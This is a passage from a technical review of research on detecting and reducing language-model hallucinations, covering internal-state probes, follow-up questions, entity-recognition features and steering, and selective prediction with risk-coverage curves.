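On the open models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, all the detectors did worse as this overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap. Wang and colleagues could not inspect GPT-5's internal states, but its stated confidence and the agreement among its repeated answers both rose with overlap. Higher confidence would be harmless if accuracy rose with it, so the detector results are the stronger evidence. This is not an exact replication of Cheang and colleagues, because shared articles are only a rough sign of what drives a particular answer.

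Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their simplified model, an association holds for 99% of cases in one region, and labels in another region are assigned by coin toss. They prove that a class of predictors that fit their training data and still generalise will be confident throughout the first region, even about cases they have never seen. These predictors are as confident about the 1% of exceptions as about the rest of the region, so a confidence threshold can't find the exceptions. But a reliable association produces few errors, so the worst cases for an observer are associations strong enough to make the model confident but wrong often enough to matter.

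However, a model can be confidently wrong for reasons other than association, and probes can find some confident errors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial questions, found that a probe was most useful among answers the model gave confidently. The probe's lead over a combination of output signals was 0.07 for Qwen3-8B but only 0.02 for two other models, and those smaller leads could be due to chance. The largest group of confident errors in the study was mistakes in computation, which have little to do with an association like Obama and Chicago.

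### Traces of the right answer

A model that wrongly answers "Chicago" may still have learned the right answer, "Honolulu". In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for such knowledge in eight models of one to eight billion parameters, asking each one 500 factual questions. They distinguished three easily confused things: whether an observer can decode the right answer from the middle layers, whether changing the final state can restore that answer to first place, and whether the model then writes a correct answer in full.

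Ruscio and Thompson counted an answer as decodable if its first token scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight rival answers. A trained probe met this standard in 27% to 31% of failures, depending on the model. A control probe trained on random labels met it in 10% to 15%. They also used two other decoding methods, and all three methods succeeded together in only 10% to 16% of failures. Whether a model counts as having an answer therefore depends partly on the decoding method.

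To restore the answer, they changed the margin at the last step:

*M* = *z*(right token) − *z*(strongest rival)

Here *z* is a token's score, and the right token comes first when *M* is positive. Raising the support for the right token to the level typical of the model's successes put it first in 83% to 92% of failures, while a random change of the same size almost never did. On five Qwen3 models, the success rate ranged from 47% to 85%. In the original eight models, however, only 31% to 38% of the full answers were then correct, because a model that correctly starts with "John" can still write the wrong surname.

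Decodable answers were no easier to restore than others. The researchers also had to know the right answer to make the change, so a successful restoration doesn't help an observer find errors.

Another of their experiments is more promising for such an observer. They found 18 to 45 cases per model in which one format of a question produced the right answer and another did not. They then copied the internal state from the successful run into the failing one at about three quarters of the network's depth. This restored the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the copied state came from a different question. The format of a question can therefore determine how much support the right answer gets, even when the model and the fact stay the same.

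### Errors that rephrasing corrects

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) used this sensitivity to classify errors. They put questions from two trivia collections to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, then repeated them with up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they called the original error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's ark. If no version produced the right answer, they called the error a confabulation, unless the model expressed uncertainty in some version. They put those errors in a third category.

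With ten paraphrases, 62% of errors were correctable, 36% persisted and 2% went into the uncertainty category. When one of the instructions told the model it could say "I don't know", the figures became 64%, 4% and 32%. Most of the persistent errors were therefore on questions where the model would express uncertainty if the prompt allowed it.

The remaining 4% were hard to detect. Methods based on uncertainty missed half of them, compared with 36% of correctable errors. Among these methods, the ones that read internal states did best on persistent errors.

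The label "correctable" is generous, because a question needs only one right answer in 30 attempts to qualify. The median correctable question got a right answer from only 13% of paraphrases on Llama and 17% on Gemma, and some of these right answers may have been lucky guesses. Applying the label also requires knowing the true answer, whereas a user who rephrases a question sees only that the answers disagree.

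A strong false association could survive every rephrasing of a question, so a persistent error does not necessarily mean that the model lacks the fact, although Kim and colleagues suggest that it usually does. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) reports that most errors on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, persist across prompts, while errors on Med-HALT, a medical test, are much more random. Confabulations in Kim and colleagues' sense probably include errors from both ignorance and well-learned mistakes, so they do not match either of Cheang and colleagues' categories.

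### Facts that a model can state separately

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied errors a model makes even though it can state the relevant facts. They wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes someone in terms that fit both scientists, then adds a fact that rules one out. For example, one description fits both Albert Einstein and Edward Witten until it says that this physicist never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, which makes Witten the right answer. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the same model whether each man had received the prize.

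They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, each with less and more reasoning. Error rates on the comparison ranged from 2.5% to 37%. Depending on the model and reasoning level, 36% to 80% of the errors came on questions where the model had answered both separate questions correctly. Random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time, so some of these cases reflect luck. But when the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning level produced no errors, which suggests that the models could make the comparison when given the facts.

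Hu and colleagues suspect that the errors come from a strong association between a candidate and some detail in the description, such as an award or a university. Errors were less frequent when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, so fame alone does not explain them.

Even on questions where Llama-3.1-8B could supply the separate facts, standard detectors that read its internal states had AUROCs of only 0.57 to 0.73 on its answers. Azaria and Mitchell's method scored 0.67.

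### Why a second question can help

A second question can reveal an error that reading one internal state misses, because the question makes the network draw on different associations. Suppose a model says that Obama was born in Chicago. If it is then asks which state he was born in, it may draw on its association between Obama and Hawaii and contradict its first answer. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the second run starts from the network's weights and a new prompt, not from the first internal state. In the earlier notation, if *Z* is the evidence from the first run and *Z*′ the evidence from the second, the total variation distance for the pair (*Z*, *Z*′) is at least as large as for *Z* alone, and it may be much larger.

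Repeating the same question helps less, because the same association is likely to determine the answer each time. Cheang and colleagues' test of agreement among five answers reached only 0.62 on associated errors.

The counts that Hu and colleagues published show how much a different question can add. The answers to the two separate questions usually imply an answer to the comparison. If a model says that Einstein won the prize and Witten did not, it should choose Witten. If it says that both won, or that neither did, its answers do not settle the matter. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with less reasoning, the results were:

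| Separate answers | Comparison right | Comparison wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with the comparison | 1,809 | 9 |
| Do not settle it | 401 | 266 |
| Contradict it | 16 | 424 |

Ranking the comparison answers from "agree" to "contradict" gives an AUROC of 0.95. In the other seven settings, the AUROC ranges from 0.90 to above 0.99. Using this check doesn't require looking anything up, but someone has to identify the deciding fact, which the design of these questions makes unusually easy.

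Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, automated a related check by removing parts of the question. In their example, a model must choose between the musicians Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The description mentions Warner Bros. Records, which fits both, and says that the musician was not associated with an act called the All-Stars, which rules out Clapton. The model chooses Clapton anyway, perhaps because it associates the label more strongly with him. If the label's name is removed, the model can rely on the clause about the All-Stars, and its answer should shift to Stewart. But if a model has already chosen Stewart because of that clause, removing the clause leaves it no basis for choosing between the two. Removing the part that led to the answer should therefore tend to correct wrong answers and make the model undecided where it was right.

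Neutralising a key phrase shifted the model's preference by about as much for right answers (0.50) as for wrong ones (0.45), so the size of this shift isn't enough to tell them apart. Tong and colleagues therefore removed an influential phrase, measured the effect of each remaining phrase, and trained a classifier on the whole pattern of effects. On questions about scientists where Llama-3.1-8B could supply the separate facts, the classifier's AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 for the internal-state detectors. It fell to 0.79 on the full set, which includes questions that depend on facts the model lacked. A classifier trained only on questions about scientists reached 0.93 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings.

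The method requires a rival answer, labelled examples and many runs of the model for each question. On school mathematics problems it scored 0.75, while one internal-state detector reached 0.81. Tong and colleagues' explanation is also incomplete. They expect the method to work best when a misleading phrase distracts the model from a fact it has learned, but it scored 0.95 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where by their own count only 11% of errors were of this kind.

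Even ordinary follow-up questions can expose an error. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) describes models that switch back and forth between answers after a false first one. One model named *The Book of Mormon* as a satirical musical about L. Ron Hubbard, briefly mentioned the correct work in a later turn, and then repeated its mistake.

A second question does not expose an error when the model's false answers are consistent with each other. If the model also gives Illinois as Obama's birthplace, its two answers agree but are both wrong. This happened in the nine errors in the top row of the table, where Claude got both separate questions wrong in a way that supported its wrong choice. To catch such an error, an observer needs a question that draws on something the model has learned correctly, or a source outside the model.

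## Experiments that change whether a model recognises a name

Most of the errors that Cheang and colleagues collected concerned people the model had learned little about, and their probes found these errors easily. Researchers can test whether the model uses the signal a probe detects by changing that signal and observing what the model writes, since the probe's success alone doesn't show this. If raising a signal for unfamiliar names makes the model decline to answer, the signal can control that behaviour, and if removing the signal makes the model stop declining, the model was relying on it.

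Such a result would also be relevant to the premise of the shared-process argument, because it would mean the single process has a separate part that responds to one cause of error.

### Sparse autoencoders and steering

Before researchers can change a signal, they have to find it among the thousands of numbers in an internal state. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train to rewrite each internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If **x** is the internal state, the autoencoder calculates an activation *a*ⱼ for each direction **d**ⱼ in the dictionary, so that

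**x** ≈ *a*₁**d**₁ + *a*₂**d**₂ + … + **b**

where **b** is a constant vector. "Sparse" means that nearly all the activations are zero for any given state. Training makes this quantity small:

‖**x** − reconstruction‖² + λ × (number of nonzero activations)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many directions, and λ sets the balance between them. This training doesn't require any text to be labelled true or false. Researchers call each direction with its activation a feature, and work out what it responds to by looking at the texts where its activation is high.

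Steering adds a multiple of one direction to the internal state while the model is running:

**x** → **x** + α**d**ⱼ

A positive α raises the feature and a negative α lowers it. The later layers then process the changed state as usual.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features that respond to whether a model recognises a name. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, songs and cities from Wikidata, a public database, along with facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They had two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, complete sentences about these facts. The researchers counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They accept that lucky guesses will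 have put some names in the wrong group.

For each feature, they measured activity at the last token of the name and calculated a separation score:

*s* = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

A feature that is active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. The researchers reversed the subtraction for unknown-entity features. They calculated the score separately for players, films, songs and cities, and chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four types. This rule excludes a feature that is active only on known basketball players, however reliably it picks them out.

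The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the chosen known-entity feature activates on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity feature activates on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The correlation between activation and a token's probability was below 0.07 in every model tested, so neither feature simply measures how predictable the words are.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of the titles and the known-entity feature on 6%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 76% and 13%. The features distinguish new songs from familiar ones, but Gemma's unknown-entity feature was inactive on almost half of the new titles.

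### Steering towards refusal and towards invention

The features came from the base version of Gemma, but Ferrando and colleagues tested their effects on the chat version, which Google had trained to decline some questions it can't answer. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities. When they raised the unknown-entity feature at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message, Gemma 2 2B declined almost all of them. They also edited the model's weights so that no layer could write anything along the feature's direction, and refusals fell sharply.

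Raising the known-entity feature had a smaller effect, lowering the refusal rate only slightly. Still, in one example, the unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but made up an answer with the feature raised. Effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama raising the known-entity feature did not reduce refusals.

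Part of the explanation may be attention, which the model needs to recall facts about a name. Raising the unknown-entity feature reduced attention to the name, even for famous names, while raising the known-entity feature increased it. This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that attention to the name was a good way to separate unassociated errors from right answers. The evidence is weaker for Gemma 2 9B, where the top unknown-entity feature reduced attention significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons.

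### How hard the researchers had to push

Ferrando and colleagues used values of α between 400 and 550, which made the added vector about twice as long as the internal state itself. Adding a vector that large can have odd effects. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unmodified Gemma 2 2B answered Berlin. With α at 200 it declined to answer, at 500 it called him a professional soccer player, and at 1,200 it produced a word fragment and then apologised.

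Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the experiment with 400 questions about unknown entities. Raising the unknown-entity feature increased Gemma 2 2B's refusal rate from 33% to 79%. Ferrando and colleagues had counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. That method would have given 92% on the same steered responses, so their figure of nearly 100% was probably somewhat too high.

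They then set the feature to particular values at the last token of the name, using 400 new questions:

| Unknown-entity feature | Value | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | median 4.8, highest 31.7 | 37.0% |
| Set to a high but normal value | 15.5 | 38.5% |
| Set to the value reached by the original steering | 117.8 | 49.0% |

Setting the feature to a high but normal value made no clear difference. It had a clear effect only at several times the highest value it reached by itself.

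Che and Li also copied feature values between matched questions about known and unknown names. The model declined questions about unknown names 27.7 percentage points more often. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from those questions into the questions about known names reproduced 12% of this difference, and copying in the opposite direction removed 7% of it. For the known-entity feature, the figures were 5% and 20%. All four effects could be due to chance.

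Another test used games and other things that have both a common and a rare name. Gemma answered more accurately when a question said "Battlefield Play4Free" than when it said "BFP4F", and across 500 such pairs the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole internal state at the name from the common-name question into the rare-name question raised accuracy by 10.6 points, while copying only the known-entity feature lowered it by 0.2 points. The internal state at the name therefore carries something the model uses to answer, but almost none of it passes through this feature.

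Editing one token can miss a signal that is also present elsewhere in the network. Che and Li found this for a different direction, one that controls whether the model obeys an instruction to refuse. Zeroing it at one token lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. Ferrando and colleagues' edit to the weights was also broader than a single token, and it is the best evidence that Gemma's refusals depend on the unknown-entity direction. The feature's normal value at the end of the name still seems to explain little.

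Damage alone does not explain the effects of strong steering. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), a study of questions in Polish, pushing the model's internal state towards unfamiliarity produced refusals in 98% of responses about known entities. Pushing it the other way cut refusals about unfamiliar entities to about 2%. Random pushes of the same size produced broken text but no refusals.

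A feature can also detect unfamiliar names without affecting refusals. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about real things and obviously invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. A linear probe separated the two groups perfectly from the fifth layer on. One feature in a late layer was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, yet multiplying it by up to 50 had no effect on refusals. A direction that separated the two groups had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that promotes refusal words. An engineer can still use such a feature to flag doubtful answers, but a developer who wants the model itself to decline would have to find or train a connection between detection and refusal.

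### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced such a connection in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a more readable stand-in, with 30 million features, for parts of the network and used it to graph which features raise or lower which others on a given prompt. They then tested the graphs by changing features in the real model.

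Their main example is Michael Batkin, a name the model does not recognise. When the model simply continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a conversation, the model apologised and said that it could find no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues explain the difference with a circuit that works like this:

1. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant raise a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default.
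2. An unfamiliar name leaves those features active, and "unknown name" features raise them further.
3. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. The model then answers "Basketball".

When the researchers raised the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Lowering these features on the question about Jordan sometimes produced a reply such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Raising the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan. Most of the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal values. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism, and they estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts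 they try.

The circuit can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. Several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined the Karpathy question too.

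*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, calls this kind of error a "misfire", which can occur when the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. That doesn't quite fit this case, because the model chose a well-known paper from Karpathy's field and so had evidently learned what he works on. The answer looks more like an associated hallucination. The weak activation of the recognition features might have warned an observer, but a single example can't show how reliable that warning would be.

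### A marker for refusal but not for error

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) looked for one feature that signals a model is about to decline and another that signals it is about to give a wrong answer, mainly in Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. Kazei calls any confident wrong answer a confabulation, whatever its cause, which is broader than Kim and colleagues' use of the word. On 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, the model gave 235 right answers and 402 wrong ones, and declined 147 times.

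A probe that read the model's internal state just before the first word of the reply separated refusals from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.94. It was 7.4 points more accurate than the best classifier that used only the question's text and category. At predicting right answers, the probe beat such classifiers by only 2.4 points.

Kazei then pushed the internal state along or against the refusal direction before the model started to write. Each row below covers 30 questions, and the size of the push is relative to the state's average length.

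| Original reply | Push | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Towards refusal, 0.9 times | 97% began with refusal words, 30% ended as refusals |
| Refusal | Away from refusal, 1.2 times | 77% became wrong answers |
| Right answer | Away from refusal, 1.2 times | 93% stayed right |

The push changed whether the model attempted an answer but did not supply missing facts. Most of its effect was on the opening word. Qwen3-1.7B usually declines with a sentence that starts "As of my knowledge cutoff". Raising a single feature associated with "As" changed the most likely first word to a refusal opening in all 30 wrong answers tested. Writing the opening for the model, without changing its internal state, also led to a completed refusal about a third of the time.

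Kazei searched all 32,768 features in the dictionary for one that marked wrong answers in the same way and found none. The features most typical of wrong answers reflected the topic or the phrasing of the question. Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer by default, and that this default produces a confabulation when the fact is missing.

This search was limited because the dictionary accounted for only half of the variation in these internal states. Kazei also read the states before the answer began, while other studies have found signals of error at the words that state the answer. The result may be specific to the model, too. In Llama 3.2 3B, a probe for right answers was 21 to 25 points more accurate than the best text-based classifier on two sets of trivia questions.

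Like the earlier studies, Kazei's found that refusal has its own signal, which researchers can change without changing the facts the model has learned. It differs from Anthropic's on the default and on the kind of cue that triggers a refusal. All of Qwen's refusals were on questions about events after its training cutoff, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. It got 102 of 153 obscure questions about earlier facts wrong and declined none, so its refusals seem to depend on dates rather than unfamiliarity.

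Kazei classes Gemma 2, like Claude, as a model that declines by default. That seems doubtful, since the unmodified Gemma 2 2B answered about two thirds of Che and Li's questions about unknown entities. Kazei also suggests that the default depends on a model's later training, which is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it by training one base model in two different ways.

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, report what sounds like the opposite result, that a small number of features drive most hallucinations in Gemma 2 9B. They measure how much feature *i* favours a wrong answer over the right one:

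*C*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ**d**ᵢ · (**u**(wrong) − **u**(right))

Here **u** is the vector the model uses to turn an internal state into a token's score. They keep the 100 features with the largest values, out of 131,072, and train a probe on them. The two findings are compatible because a feature can contribute to an error without marking the answer as wrong. A feature that promotes "Chicago" has a high *C*ᵢ on a question where Chicago is wrong, but it helps the model when Chicago is right. Calculating a feature's contribution also requires knowing the right answer.

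### Recognising a name and knowing the answer

Ferrando and colleagues' definition of a known name allows many errors. They collected six kinds of fact about films: director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration and cast. A film counts as known if the model gets two of them right, even if it gets the other four wrong.

The known-entity feature often can't separate those right answers from the wrong ones, even in principle. In "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the name comes before the words that specify which fact is wanted. The feature can't reflect later words, so its value is the same if the sentence continues with the film's duration instead. If the model gets the director right and the duration wrong, an observer who reads only this feature can't tell the two cases apart (the total variation distance between them is 0). That observer can still find many errors about unfamiliar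 films.

The forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* gives an example in Arabic, where the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Steering with the entity-recognition features still works on this false association. Recognition lets the model use whatever it has learned about a name, true or false.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features more closely related to whether an answer is correct. Using only questions that a chat model had answered rather than refused, they read its internal states after the whole question but before the answer, when those states can reflect both the name and the fact requested. For each feature, they compared the average activation before right answers and before wrong ones, relative to how much the activation varied, and they again chose the feature that did best across types of entity. In Gemma 2B, an older model,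 the best feature had an AUROC of 0.73 on new questions. With a cut-off, it had an F1 score of 0.72. F1 is high only if a classifier catches most of its targets and raises few false alarms. On ordinary web text, the same feature responds to statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation.

That is well above chance, but features that predict errors do not necessarily cause them. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) tested such features on multiple-choice questions, pushing each one at three strengths. The effect on the model's choice grew steadily with the strength of the push in 51.8% of cases for the selected features, compared with 46.6% for randomly chosen ones.

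## Letting a model decline to answer

A signal that predicts errors is useful even if it has no influence on what the model writes, because the program around the model can act on it. Researchers call this selective prediction. A predictor proposes an answer *ŷ* to a question *x*, a confidence score *s* rates that answer, and a threshold τ decides whether the user sees it:

show *ŷ* if *s*(*x*, *ŷ*) ≥ τ, otherwise decline

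Two quantities describe the result:

coverage *c* = (questions answered) / (all questions)

risk *r* = (wrong answers shown) / (questions answered)

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, trace the idea of letting a model decline to answer to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on pattern recognition. Chow's rule rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class is below a threshold. If those probabilities are exact, no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rejection rate. In 2010 Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener studied a classifier that answers only when every candidate rule that fits its training examples gives the same answer. If the examples contain no mistakes and the true rule is among the candidates, this classifier is never wrong when it answers, though it may answer rarely.

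### Reading a risk–coverage curve

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Ranked from the highest confidence to the lowest, the answers are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong. Lowering the threshold admits them one at a time:

| Answers shown | Coverage | Wrong answers shown | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
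| 10 | 100% | 4 | 40% |

A risk–coverage curve plots the last column against the second. Someone who can tolerate one wrong answer in five would choose 60% coverage here, the highest at which the curve is below 20%. A useless score would withhold right and wrong answers in proportion, so its curve would on average be flat at 40%. A perfect score would keep risk at zero up to 60% coverage.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes performance across all thresholds, and lower is better. With many questions and the same 40% error rate, a useless score has an AURC of 0.40 and a perfect one about 0.09. AURC also falls when the model makes fewer errors, so it depends on both the quality of the answers and how well the score ranks them.

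None of this depends on how the system produces its answers. If *r*₀ is the error rate when the system answers everything and *w* is the error rate among the answers it withholds, then

*r*₀ = *c* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × *w*

Declining to answer lowers the error rate exactly when the withheld answers are wrong more often than average. A single network can produce all the answers, right and wrong, and the score. The method needs errors to be more common at low scores, whether or not they have a separate cause.

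### Three confidence scores and what they miss

The cheapest score is the probability the model gave to its own answer, usually as an average over the answer's tokens:

*s* = (1/*L*) × Σ log *p*(token *j* | question, earlier tokens)

where *L* is the number of tokens. This score depends on wording as well as on facts. A model that is sure of a fact but could express it in five ways may give each version a low probability.

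Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues tested at length in *Nature* in 2024, corrects for this. The program asks the same question several times and groups answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, then

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

High entropy means low confidence. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, and ten that split five, three and two among three meanings have an entropy of 1.03. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday give 1.10, the maximum for three answers. The measure can penalise good answers when a question has many correct replies, such as a request to name any city in France. It also rates the question rather than the answer, so "Canberra" and "Sydney" get the same score if they are answers to the same question. Zhang and colleagues therefore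 always return the model's most likely answer and use the samples only for the score.

For the third score, the program gives the model the question and its proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". Like any second question, this can expose an error unless the false association that produced the error also leads the model to rate the answer as true.

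All three scores miss errors that the model repeats confidently. If a model says in all ten samples that Obama was born in Chicago, the entropy is 0, the same as for its surest correct answers, so no threshold can remove that error without removing those answers too. If 500 of 1,000 questions have an entropy of 0 and the model gets 40 of those 500 wrong, the error rate can't fall below 8% unless the system declines every question. A probe, used as a fourth score, may find some of these errors, but Cheang and colleagues' probes found few of those that came from strong associations.

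### A model's check of its own answer

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested whether the self-check is worth the extra run. Five open models with roughly one to eight billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, and TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. Phalod took the option with the highest average probability per token as the model's answer, then asked the same model whether that answer was true. The comparison method chose and scored options by total probability, which needs no second run.

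| Model and test | Average probability, AUROC | Self-check, AUROC | Total probability, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Phi-2, science | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, misconceptions | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, misconceptions | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, misconceptions | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

When Qwen2.5-7B answered science questions with a limit of 10% errors among the answers shown, the system could answer fewer than 1% of questions using average probability, 33% using total probability, and 46% using the self-check. When the system answered 80% of questions, though, total probability had a lower error rate than the self-check, 23.5% against 27.1%. Total probability sometimes chooses a different option, so part of this advantage may come from better answers rather than a better ranking.

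The self-check did worse on misconceptions, as we would expect if models approve the myths they have learned. Phalod mentions a similar explanation but notes that the two tests differ in too many ways to establish it. Rewording the prompt also raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on the misconceptions from 0.55 to 0.62.

TinyLlama's 0.36 is odd because it means the model rated its wrong answers higher than its right ones. Reversing the score would give 0.64, better than either probability score. But on science questions the same self-check scored 0.53, so reversing it there would make it slightly worse than chance. An observer would need labelled examples of the relevant kind of question to know whether to reverse the score.

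### How many right answers caution costs

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that scores like these are too weak to eliminate hallucinations without unacceptable tradeoffs. Most of the AUROC values they collected from earlier studies were between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task in Farquhar and colleagues' study. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini only 0.68 to 0.72 when it wrote biographies.

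To show what such values cost, they simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They drew the scores of right answers from one distribution, Beta(1.8, 1), and those of wrong answers from another, Beta(1, 1.3), which overlaps it heavily. Then they adjusted the scores to be almost perfectly calibrated. The AUROC was 0.71. For a threshold *t* on the unadjusted scores,

share of right answers discarded = *t*^1.8

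share of wrong answers kept = (1 − *t*)^1.3

Cutting errors from 25% to 5% means keeping one wrong answer in five, which requires a *t* of about 0.71. By this formula, the system then discards about 54% of its right answers, close to the 52% that Yona and colleagues report from the simulation. They call this loss a "utility tax" and put it at about 28% for an AUROC of 0.85, and under 5% only for an AUROC of 0.95 or higher.

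The 5% here is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. Out of every 100 questions, the simulated system gives about 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so about 12% of the answers a user sees are wrong. To bring that share, which is the risk as defined above, down to 5%, the system would have to discard about 97% of its right answers, much more than the headline number.

However, the share of right answers lost depends on the shape of the two distributions as well as on the AUROC. The familiarity signal in the thousand-answer example has an AUROC of 0.82. Because most errors lack the signal, discarding answers without it cuts errors from 25% to 6.5% of all questions and loses only 10% of the right answers. Yona and colleagues accept this point and advise researchers to publish the whole curve instead of an AUROC.

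They also overstate the gap when they describe 0.95 as far above any method yet reported for questions that depend heavily on knowledge. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe and Tong and colleagues' method of removing key phrases both reached 0.95 on short trivia answers. However, neither result covers the obscure facts that most concern Yona and colleagues, and both methods need labelled examples.

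From these numbers they conjecture that models may lack the power to separate truths from errors perfectly. This is much weaker than the conclusion of the shared-process argument, since even an AUROC of 0.71 is well above chance. Their supporting evidence is mixed:

- Probes often generalise poorly, and some errors come with high confidence. Yona and colleagues infer that the necessary information is often missing from the internal states. A probe's failure on new material may only mean that the information takes a different form there.
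- Researchers have trained models to confess deliberate violations of safety rules, but the habit did not extend to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues conclude that a model can't report errors it doesn't represent. Another possibility is that it represents some of them without any connection to its reports, much as Gemma 2 2B had a feature that picked out invented names but had no effect on refusals.
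- On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, no model combined high accuracy with very few errors. Most answered nearly everything, which may be a result of tests that reward guessing as much as of any limit on what the models could separate.

### Hedging instead of declining

Yona and colleagues propose a way to avoid losing right answers when a model declines. They redefine a hallucination as a confident error, so a wrong answer with a suitable warning no longer counts as one. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. If it can only answer or decline, it must either show 40 errors or withhold 60 right answers. Hedging lets it show all 100 and mark them as uncertain. They compare a model that hedges to a doctor, whom patients trust for distinguishing a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis.

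The hedges have to vary with the model's confidence, because a warning on every answer would be useless. They measure confidence in a claim by repeating the question and counting contradictions:

confidence = 1 − (answers that contradict the claim) / (answers sampled)

A second measure, decisiveness, is the probability a reader would give the claim from its wording alone. A reply's faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and decisiveness. For example, if four of ten further answers contradict a claim, confidence is 0.6. A flat assertion with a decisiveness of 1 then has a faithfulness of 0.6, while "probably, but I'm not certain" might come close to 1. When all confidence levels are weighted equally, current models typically average 0.5 to 0.7, where 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to the confidence.

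Yona and colleagues consider this goal feasible in principle because a model would only have to match its words to its own internal state, not find out whether that state corresponds to the truth. They also think models with access to a search engine need the same ability in order to decide when to look something up and how much to trust the result.

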